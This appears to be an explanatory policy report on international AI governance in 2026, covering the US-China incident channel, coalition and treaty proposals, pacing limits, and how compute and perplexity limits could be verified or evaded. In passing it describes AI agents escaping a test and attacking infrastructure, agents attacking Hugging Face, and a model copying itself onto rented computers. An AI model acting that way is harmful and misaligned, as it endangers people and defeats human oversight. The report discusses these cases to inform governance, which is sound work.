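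A channel between Washington and Beijing could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power grid. China might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. A prompt warning from Washington, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, would make that less likely. But the company would first have to tell the US government, which would then have to admit a dangerous failure to its main rival. China might also suspect that the warning was a cover story.

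The governments have said little about how they would deal with these problems. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave no start date for the channel (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). Officials also had not explained publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

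Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. This could eventually give China some of what the institute network gives its members. But ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Kratsios also wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

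### What did the Shenzhen meeting change?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. They were friendly in public but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

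The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, shows that he counted this among the trip's major achievements. Such an agreement would go further than the 2024 one, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

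How much further the understanding between Trump and Xi goes depends on what "major" and "involved" mean. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets in one minute is involved, but can't have checked them. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Verifying compliance would also be difficult, because a drone looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its target.

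The evidence for a wider agreement is weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed to establish such guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and the Reuters report on Bessent's interview mentions unspecified "other safeguards" but not "minimum guardrails". Until one of the governments publishes a list of the guardrails, it is safer to treat them as an intention.

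The columnist Gideon Rachman wrote that "nothing of significance was agreed" at the Shenzhen summit where Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin (*The trouble with the middle powers project*, The Straits Times, 2026). This doesn't directly contradict Bessent, who was describing the meeting between Trump and Xi. But it is a reasonable description of the AI results too, if "significant" means that a government gave something up. Both leaders could accept Bessent's version without cancelling a weapon or delaying a model.

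Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that a government with this policy would ever agree to slow down.

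Competition doesn't rule out every agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and continued to build missiles. A hotline helps both sides even if each is trying to win, but a limit on AI development would require each to give up a possible advantage. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University argued that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their rivalry makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

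### What can the middle powers do?

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, which have considerable resources but can't set the terms of AI development alone. The United States and China together spend more on AI than the rest of the world. Chatham House, a British think tank, reports private AI investment of $110 billion in the United States and expected Chinese investment of $98 billion in 2025, though these figures don't measure quite the same thing.

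The middle powers control some things the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japanese companies supply essential materials. Many middle powers also have rich customers. Aguirre wants every country to exclude AI companies that don't meet basic safety requirements, which a government can do without waiting for a treaty.

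A company might stop selling in one small country that did this, but it could hardly abandon the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea together. But companies could follow the rules on products they sell abroad while continuing to develop more dangerous models at home. The middle powers also depend on the United States for defence as well as AI, so Washington could retaliate severely if they banned American models. Rachman thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse.

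Their cooperation has so far avoided such confrontations. Britain has made agreements on AI with Singapore and Canada, and most members of the institute network are middle powers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Chan and Alden warn that rival groups led by the G7 and by China could divide the world's AI standards between them.

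Britain is trying to involve everyone through the Group of Twenty (G20), whose presidency it takes over for 2027. Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency. He wants common principles and standards that give governments more transparency and access, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government is presenting Britain as an honest broker.

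On 30 November Burnham gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", and four aims, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

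Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Britain will set out the full priorities for its G20 presidency after the Miami summit, according to a minister's written answer to the UK Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain won't chair a G20 leaders' meeting until November 2027, and Burnham admits that the world can't wait that long.

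Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of both the United States and China. It is hard to dispute that any limit on development would need both, since the leading companies are in those two countries. The G20 also works by consensus, so either country could block the compact, and the United States has already asked the group not to govern AI.

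Some parts of the compact depend less on the great powers. The middle powers could agree among themselves on what counts as a serious incident, how to report one and how to test a model, and leave the agreement open for others to join. That wouldn't stop an American or Chinese company from building something dangerous, but it would give the great powers a working text to adopt if they changed their minds.

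States may coordinate on AI only after something goes wrong. In a March report, Chatham House (2026) argued that lasting systems of governance are more often built after a failure than before one, and that an AI crisis might briefly make cooperation possible. One of its examples is the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders, including when and where they happened. Governments could act this quickly partly because experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had written voluntary guidelines for such reporting, published in 1985.

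## What kinds of AI alliance have been proposed?

After Chernobyl, governments had voluntary guidelines to work from. Researchers, campaigners and company leaders have likewise been drafting proposals for AI alliances, from a club of democracies to a United Nations platform with oversight powers. The proposals differ in who would found the alliance, who could join, and what would happen to non-members.

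### A club of democracies

Since 2024 Dario Amodei has argued that democracies should use their lead in AI to set terms for other countries, a strategy he first called an "entente". His fullest version, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), proposes that like-minded democracies share advanced chips and chipmaking machines and deny both to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend each other against AI attacks, and reject the use of AI for repression. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Others could join once they met the coalition's standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world eventually would. The founders would encourage countries to join by increasing the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying out, much as a climate club does with tariffs.

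O'Keefe (2024) had worked out a similar plan in more detail in *Chips for Peace*. Members would make three commitments: to hold their own AI companies to common safety standards, to share AI's benefits (especially with poorer members), and to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. They could enforce the last commitment through chips, because the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain and could cut off a country that refused. An international organisation would publish the standards, and members would write them into their own laws. The organisation's experts and other members would check each member's compliance, and a member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its access to chips.

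Sharing benefits can weaken this threat. O'Keefe warns that a country might accept chips or a copy of a model and then leave the alliance and keep them. It would be safer to offer access to a model that runs in another member's data centre, because the host could cut off that access. But a poorer country might not want to depend on a service that a foreign government could withdraw.

The United States tried to sort countries in a similar way by itself. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a January 2025 rule let close allies buy chips with almost no limits and barred arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia from buying any. Most of the world fell in between, including NATO members such as Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania. In *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, Turkel reports that critics found the system unrealistic and unenforceable, and argues that export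 controls should constrain adversaries, not allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

*The AGI Entente Delusion*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, calls the whole strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's own security interests, because the first country to build a superintelligent machine gains nothing by being first if nobody knows how to control it. Amodei's best reply is that a coalition with a comfortable lead can slow down to work on control without being overtaken, whereas one that is level with its rival can't. The plan's safety therefore depends on how willing the coalition's founders are to use up their lead, and in June Amodei had not yet asked them to.

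### Four levels of agreement with rivals

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown in AI development untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies held back. By September he wanted one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. But he now believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

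His plan starts with evaluators inside companies and limits agreed among democracies, and then turns to rivals such as China. For these talks he ranked four possible agreements by difficulty, according to Huamani and Chan:

1. Ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
2. Test models before release for dangers such as hacking, possibly through a global standards body.
3. Set a speed limit on AI that can improve itself.
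4. Substantially slow all AI development, or even pause it.

A government loses little by accepting the ban, since few governments want terrorists to have biological weapons. It loses more by accepting the speed limit, but Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little advantage. He compares the speed limit to Cold War limits on missiles, which left each side able to deter the other.

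One weakness of the comparison is that a small secret advantage in self-improvement can grow, while a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance much. Suppose an agreement lets each side's AI double in ability every 12 months, but one side's secretly doubles every 10. After five years, the honest side's AI has doubled five times and the cheat's six times, so the cheat's AI is twice as capable.

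In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it. Anthropic offered a first number on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the offer extremely small. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei called the wait an experiment and a "first small step", and he also wants a law with speed limits that would bind every company.

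The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so it seems Amodei would accept the fourth level only as a slowdown.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, wants to go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead through an executive council. Other powerful states might later join the council, and every country would be expected to join the treaty.

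The treaty would ban anyone from training a model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could train another like it, though people could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 of the leading AI chips of 2025, worth about $500,000 that year, outside a monitored site.

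A limit on computing would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 operations to train today would take only 10^24 in two years, which would be legal. The draft therefore also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. A technical body would coordinate efforts to track chips and check how people use them. Countries that joined would get security and access to permitted AI, while those that refused would face sanctions and, if necessary, the coalition would disrupt their projects.

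Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty. They list its drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, the end of America's lead, leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They reply that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, a risk no government would tolerate from a nuclear plant. They propose building up to the full treaty in stages.

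People can accept a figure like that and still reject the treaty. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. But Amodei thinks developers can make the risk very small by building AI carefully, whereas Scher and colleagues think nobody is close to knowing how to do that. They disagree more about whether a few years of careful work would be enough than about how dangerous AI is now.

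### Middle powers and shared laboratories

Both of those plans leave the leading powers in charge. Under another proposal, Britain, France and other European countries would first form a coalition open to any willing state, then press those powers to join. Members would refuse to buy AI that failed common safety rules, and could announce in advance which kinds of AI development they would treat as a threat to their security.

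*Chips for Peace* can't work without the chip-making machines, materials and factories that middle powers control, so their governments could demand a share in writing the rules before they agree to enforce them. They would have to do so together, because the United States could retaliate, and it could put far more pressure on the Netherlands alone than on a group of its closest allies.

Governments could also build advanced AI jointly instead of restraining separate projects. One model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European states founded in 1954. It now has 25 member states and about 2,500 staff, and publishes its results. Another is Intelsat, which a group of mostly Western countries created in 1964 to run communications satellites. Countries bought shares in it, and those with larger shares had more votes; the United States began with 61 percent.

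A shared laboratory wouldn't end a race unless its members also closed or limited their own companies' projects. CERN never faced this problem, because no company was competing with it to discover particles. The laboratory would also concentrate dangerous knowledge in one place. A LessWrong comment, *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, says that advocates must explain who would run such a project, who would pay, and what would happen if the United States and China disagreed. One possible answer is to tie votes to money, as Intelsat did. This persuaded the Americans to share a technology in which they led, and other countries accepted it because they got a service they couldn't yet build. It would be harder to persuade China to accept a minority vote over superintelligence.

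### A registry and a UN platform

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a much lighter arrangement, a Scenario Response Registry, on the assumption that prevention will sometimes fail. An independent panel would write a list of possible emergencies, and AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

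One scenario might be a model that copies itself onto rented computers. The developer might plan to ask the cloud provider to shut those computers down at once, while the provider plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they would leave the model running for days. The registry would expose this conflict before the emergency.

A company could file an impressive plan and then ignore it. To prevent this, Mengesha proposes rewarding good plans with government contracts or lighter regulation, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they don't act as promised. The registry also can't help after a disaster that nobody survives. Mengesha accepts that prevention matters most for existential risks, but argues that even very reliable prevention will let some smaller failures through. Companies and governments that disagree about how likely a disaster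 is can still say what they would do if it happened.

*Coordinated Pausing* applies a similar if-then rule to prevention. If a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers, once notified, would pause related work. They would resume only after analysing the problem and adding suitable safeguards. Developers would not have to agree on a speed for the whole industry, but each would have a reason to choose tests its models were likely to pass.

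At the other extreme, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, built on existing UN offices. The paper came from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, and a Chinese researcher and a British-based researcher led the work. The proposed platform would coordinate other bodies, set standards and have some oversight powers. Experts would handle routine risks, and national leaders would discuss the gravest ones. Treaties would gradually introduce binding duties.

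The United States opposes any global governance of AI, and could ignore an Assembly mandate or veto enforcement by the Security Council. Advocates can reply that the early steps, such as sharing warnings and recognising one another's tests, don't need American consent. But those steps alone wouldn't restrain the companies with the most advanced models.

The table compares the proposals. They give no staff numbers, so the last column is a judgement based on the work each would involve.

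| Design | Founders | Who may join | Duties | Benefits | Outsiders | Central staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Like-minded democracies | Countries that meet its standards | Common safety rules, no AI repression | Chips, trade, shared defence | No advanced chips | Few or none |
| *Chips for Peace* | United States and allies | Most states that accept the rules; China undecided | Regulate AI, share benefits, control exports | Chips, models, aid | No chips for high-risk AI | Moderate: standards and inspections |
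| Agreement with rivals | United States, other democracies, China | Not settled | From banning a few uses to a pause | Rivals accept the same limits | Not settled | None, or a testing body |
| Treaty against superintelligence | United States and China | Every state | No large training runs or related research | Security, access to permitted AI | Sanctions, possible disruption | Large: tracking chips worldwide |
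| Middle-power coalition | Britain, France and others | Any willing state | Common rules for their markets | More bargaining power | Unsafe products lose access | Small |
| Shared laboratory | States that pay for it | States that buy a share | Money, perhaps limits on other projects | Votes and use of the results | Buy access or go without | Thousands, if it resembles CERN |
| Response registry | A public authority | Companies and agencies with a role in emergencies | File and keep response plans | Contracts, lighter regulation | Lose those rewards | Small |
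| UN platform | UN members | Every state | Few at first, more through treaties | A vote, technical help | Almost none | Moderate, mostly existing offices |

### Who gave the founders the right?

Most of these designs would let a small group make rules that affect everyone, and one objection is that this is unfair. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) points out that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as places that might receive benefits. Yet many have weak hospitals and poor computer security, so an engineered virus or a cyberattack could hurt them most. The treaty against superintelligence would start with a council of two countries that together have about a fifth of the world's people.

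Ryan also argues, on practical grounds, that inspectors need to see what is happening wherever the danger is, not only in countries that already trust each other, and that governments are more likely to admit them under rules they helped write. He wants the states most exposed to AI risks to help set testing standards, and he wants a body with wider support than any one coalition to have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems.

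The founders may also have interests of their own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares. Even a sincere person can find a slowdown easier to support if it begins while his company is ahead. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects that the entente divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and would strengthen the American military, which the magazine considers dangerous. Amodei would require members to have safeguards against abusing AI, but the founders could hardly expel the United States for breaking that rule, since the coalition would depend on American chips and companies.

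Supporters of a small coalition can fairly reply that most people have no say now either. A few companies decide how fast to develop AI, and a coalition of elected governments would be more accountable than they are. The UN is also imperfectly representative, because every member has one vote in the General Assembly, whether it has a billion people or ten thousand, and many member governments were never freely elected.

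The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. Ryan cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a system built for rivals as well as friends. But the two superpowers wrote most of it, and nearly every other country joined later. Many still resent that the treaty let five members keep their bombs. A few founders can therefore get other countries to accept their rules, especially if the main rivals are among the founders, but privileges they write for themselves can cause disputes for decades.

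How much consent the founders need also depends on what they do to outsiders. If several democracies slow down their own companies, people elsewhere may wait longer for new medicines, but they keep their own choices. The case for giving outsiders a vote is much stronger if those democracies decide who may buy chips, because that limits what other countries can build. O'Keefe partly accepts this and proposes that the countries likely to receive benefits help shape *Chips for Peace* from the beginning. Founders could also let later members vote on rule changes, though each new vote would make quick decisions harder.

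### Would those left out form a rival bloc?

Excluded countries might build their own alliance instead of waiting for admission. The World Internet Conference criticises "small cliques" that write exclusive rules, and argues that export controls have damaged trust without stopping the spread of AI. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and is building its own chip industry. O'Keefe concedes that if the chip effort succeeds, it would seriously weaken *Chips for Peace* unless China were a member.

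Intelsat had a rival of this kind in Intersputnik, a satellite network that the Soviet Union and eight allies founded in 1971, with an equal vote for each member. The two systems did each other little harm, and Russia later joined Intelsat. Two AI blocs would be more dangerous, because each might expect the other to use a breakthrough against it, and so take more risks to reach one first.

A rival also limits how much a coalition can delay AI by slowing down. If the rival keeps going at the original speed, the coalition can't delay by more than its lead without falling behind. Suppose the coalition is six months ahead, which is about how long Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company would take to catch up during an American pause. If the coalition stops, the rival catches up in six months. If it continues at half speed, the rival catches up in twelve, but by then the coalition has made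 six months of progress, so it has still delayed its most advanced AI by only six months.

That is less than the year or two Amodei wants. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing.

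Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic, because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, having more computing power becomes like having more researchers. If China could therefore go only half as fast as the United States at full speed, the United States could slow to half speed indefinitely and keep its lead. Parrack says the argument could fail, for instance if export controls broke down, or if China pooled its computing power and the United States did not. If four American companies split the American computing power equally, each would have only a little over twice as much as a single Chinese project.

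Amodei wants to keep the export controls while negotiating with China. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM, and the superpowers still agreed to limit their missiles. This suggests that a coalition that withholds chips from China could still agree with it to test models or ban a few dangerous uses.

A promise to share the gains could make a wider agreement more attractive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China agree that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting everything. If the value of a share rises with its square root, for example, the guarantee is worth about 4.5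 (the square root of 20) and the gamble only 2 (a fifth of the square root of 100). The countries would have to make the deal before either knew who would win. They would also need a way to hold the winner to it, since the winner would no longer have a reason to share.

Without such compensation, a general pause would be a bad deal for China, because it would preserve America's nine-to-one advantage in computing power. China could more easily accept an equal limit on the size of training runs, because under the limit of 10^24 operations, American companies could train more models than Chinese companies could, but not larger ones.

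## How could an alliance check and enforce its rules?

An equal limit on training runs would do little if either side could secretly exceed it. An alliance has no police of its own, so its members must be able to notice violations and be willing to respond. Both are hard to achieve with AI, because a training run happens inside an ordinary-looking building and produces a file that anyone who has it can copy.

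### Counting chips and watching the doors

The most capable models still need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. An alliance could therefore audit chips much as nuclear inspectors audit plutonium. Suppose manufacturers report shipping 1,000,000 chips, owners declare where they are, and inspectors find 985,000. The other 15,000 may be in a secret data centre. To find them, Scher and colleagues propose tracing the supply chain and interviewing industry workers. A large data centre needs hardware suppliers and cooling technicians as well as researchers, so many people know it exists.

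At a declared site, inspectors have to make sure that nobody secretly adds or removes chips. American and Soviet inspectors began a similar job in 1988, watching the gates of each other's missile factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that both sides jointly monitor the entrances to data centres, and rates this as highly feasible within two years. Inspectors would probably also install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips.

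Cameras can't show what the chips are computing. Monitoring devices on the chips might, but Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist tampering by a government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen racks for tampering, which would also protect trade secrets. This wouldn't take many people, because if an operator had tampered with 1 percent of its racks, a random check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

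Governments may refuse to let inspectors in. The Soviet Union's refusal held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spies instead. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its operators are training a model or serving customers.

Employees can often tell whether what their employer has told inspectors is true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests letting them see some of it in confidence, so that they can report false statements. The paper also says governments will probably use their own intelligence services, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. Countries with weak intelligence services would have to rely on countries with stronger ones. A lean alliance might therefore get much of its evidence from its most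 powerful members, who would decide what to share.

| Means of checking | What it could reveal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International chip register | Missing chips | Proposed; governments license some exports |
| Joint monitoring of data centres | Chips that someone adds or removes | Ordinary technology, but no agreement to use it |
| Monitoring devices on chips | What the chips are doing | Research |
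| Evaluators inside companies | How fast models are improving, and how safely | Early trials at a few American companies |
| Protection for whistleblowers | False declarations and secret projects | Some national and state laws, no international system |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | In use, but mostly secret |

### A limit that has to keep falling

Whether 15,000 missing chips matter depends on how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model, and that amount keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many models and tests on a single scale to compare how much computing different models needed to reach the same ability. It estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year.

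Suppose an alliance bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A year later, a company could get the same ability from a sixth as many operations. To keep the most capable legal model at the same level, the alliance would have to divide its limit by six every year:

| Years after the agreement | Limit that holds ability steady | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 operations | About 29,000 |
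| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 4,800 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 800 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 130 |

The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At the start, the 15,000 missing chips would take more than six months to complete one forbidden run. A year later, they could complete three such runs at once in 100 days. By the third year, inspectors would have to look for groups of 130 chips, which many universities and small companies might own for harmless reasons.

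Nobody knows the rate precisely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an older estimate of about threefold a year. If negotiators planned for threefold and the actual rate was sixfold, their limit would be four times too high after two years.

The limit may also be set too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit of 10^26 at the beginning of the year would not have affected them. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing, because unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. A reply pointed out that Kaplan's statement doesn't cover every model, so the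 largest may have used more.

Even under the limit of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a model that needs 10^26 today would become legal in just over two and a half years. The draft's restrictions on research would slow this down, but new ideas are far easier to hide than data centres.

### Could the alliance limit something else?

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Researchers often express loss as perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

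This would count better algorithms as well as more chips, which is why a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered it much better than a limit on computing alone. Measuring perplexity can also reveal sudden changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years.

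However, pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning.

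Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it would meet any minimum perplexity requirement. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. The paper still supports the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply.

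In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of computing that a company spends on making its models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and about half of the computing goes to serving customers. Companies would log the purpose of every computing job and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen admit a determined company could falsify these logs, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

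Both designs let unused potential build up, so progress could jump if the agreement collapsed. Under a limit on loss, companies can keep discovering better algorithms, and under a limit on the share of computing, they keep chips that they could quickly switch back to research. The delay might still be worthwhile, but each member would know that the first to leave could gain a great deal within weeks.

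### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of how much an outsider can learn inside an AI company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

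Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main analysis of test scores put the speedup at 1.9 times, but other reasonable choices in the analysis put it anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The team guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Outside access revealed information that Anthropic had not published. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)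 agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Before METR had reached any conclusion, the company also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. An alliance would need that kind of check to enforce Dean and Larsen's limit.

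An earlier trial had gone more smoothly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, disclosed few redactions that mattered to its conclusions. That trial examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, whereas the later one examined how the company makes progress. Competitors most want to know this, and an agreement on pacing would have to measure it.

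A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full version. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Showing secrets to a few legislators may work within a friendly country. It would be much harder between the United States and China, because a Chinese inspector would learn exactly what Anthropic wants to keep from competitors.

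Access to models is also voluntary. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). To get dependable access, an alliance would need its members to require it by law.

### Making cheating a bad bet

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an agreement needs neither trust nor perfect verification, so long as cheating is likely enough to be detected and the penalty is large enough. Suppose cheating brings a country 10 units and the penalty is 20. The country gains on average from cheating only if the chance of detection is below 50 percent. Three independent checks that each had a 30 percent chance of detecting it would together have a 66 percent chance (1 − 0.7^3), which would be enough. The combined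 chance would be much lower if all three checks depended on records that the country controlled. No later penalty would matter, though, if the country gained a decisive military advantage first.

The mildest penalty is loss of the benefits of membership, such as access to models or shared research. It needs no force and gives little cause for war, but it works only on members who value what they would lose. Export controls have the same limit. The United States already denies China the best chips, so it can't threaten to withhold them. It could offer to relax the controls in return for compliance, but China would keep the chips it had bought if it later broke the agreement. As algorithms improve, a country can also do more with the chips it already has.

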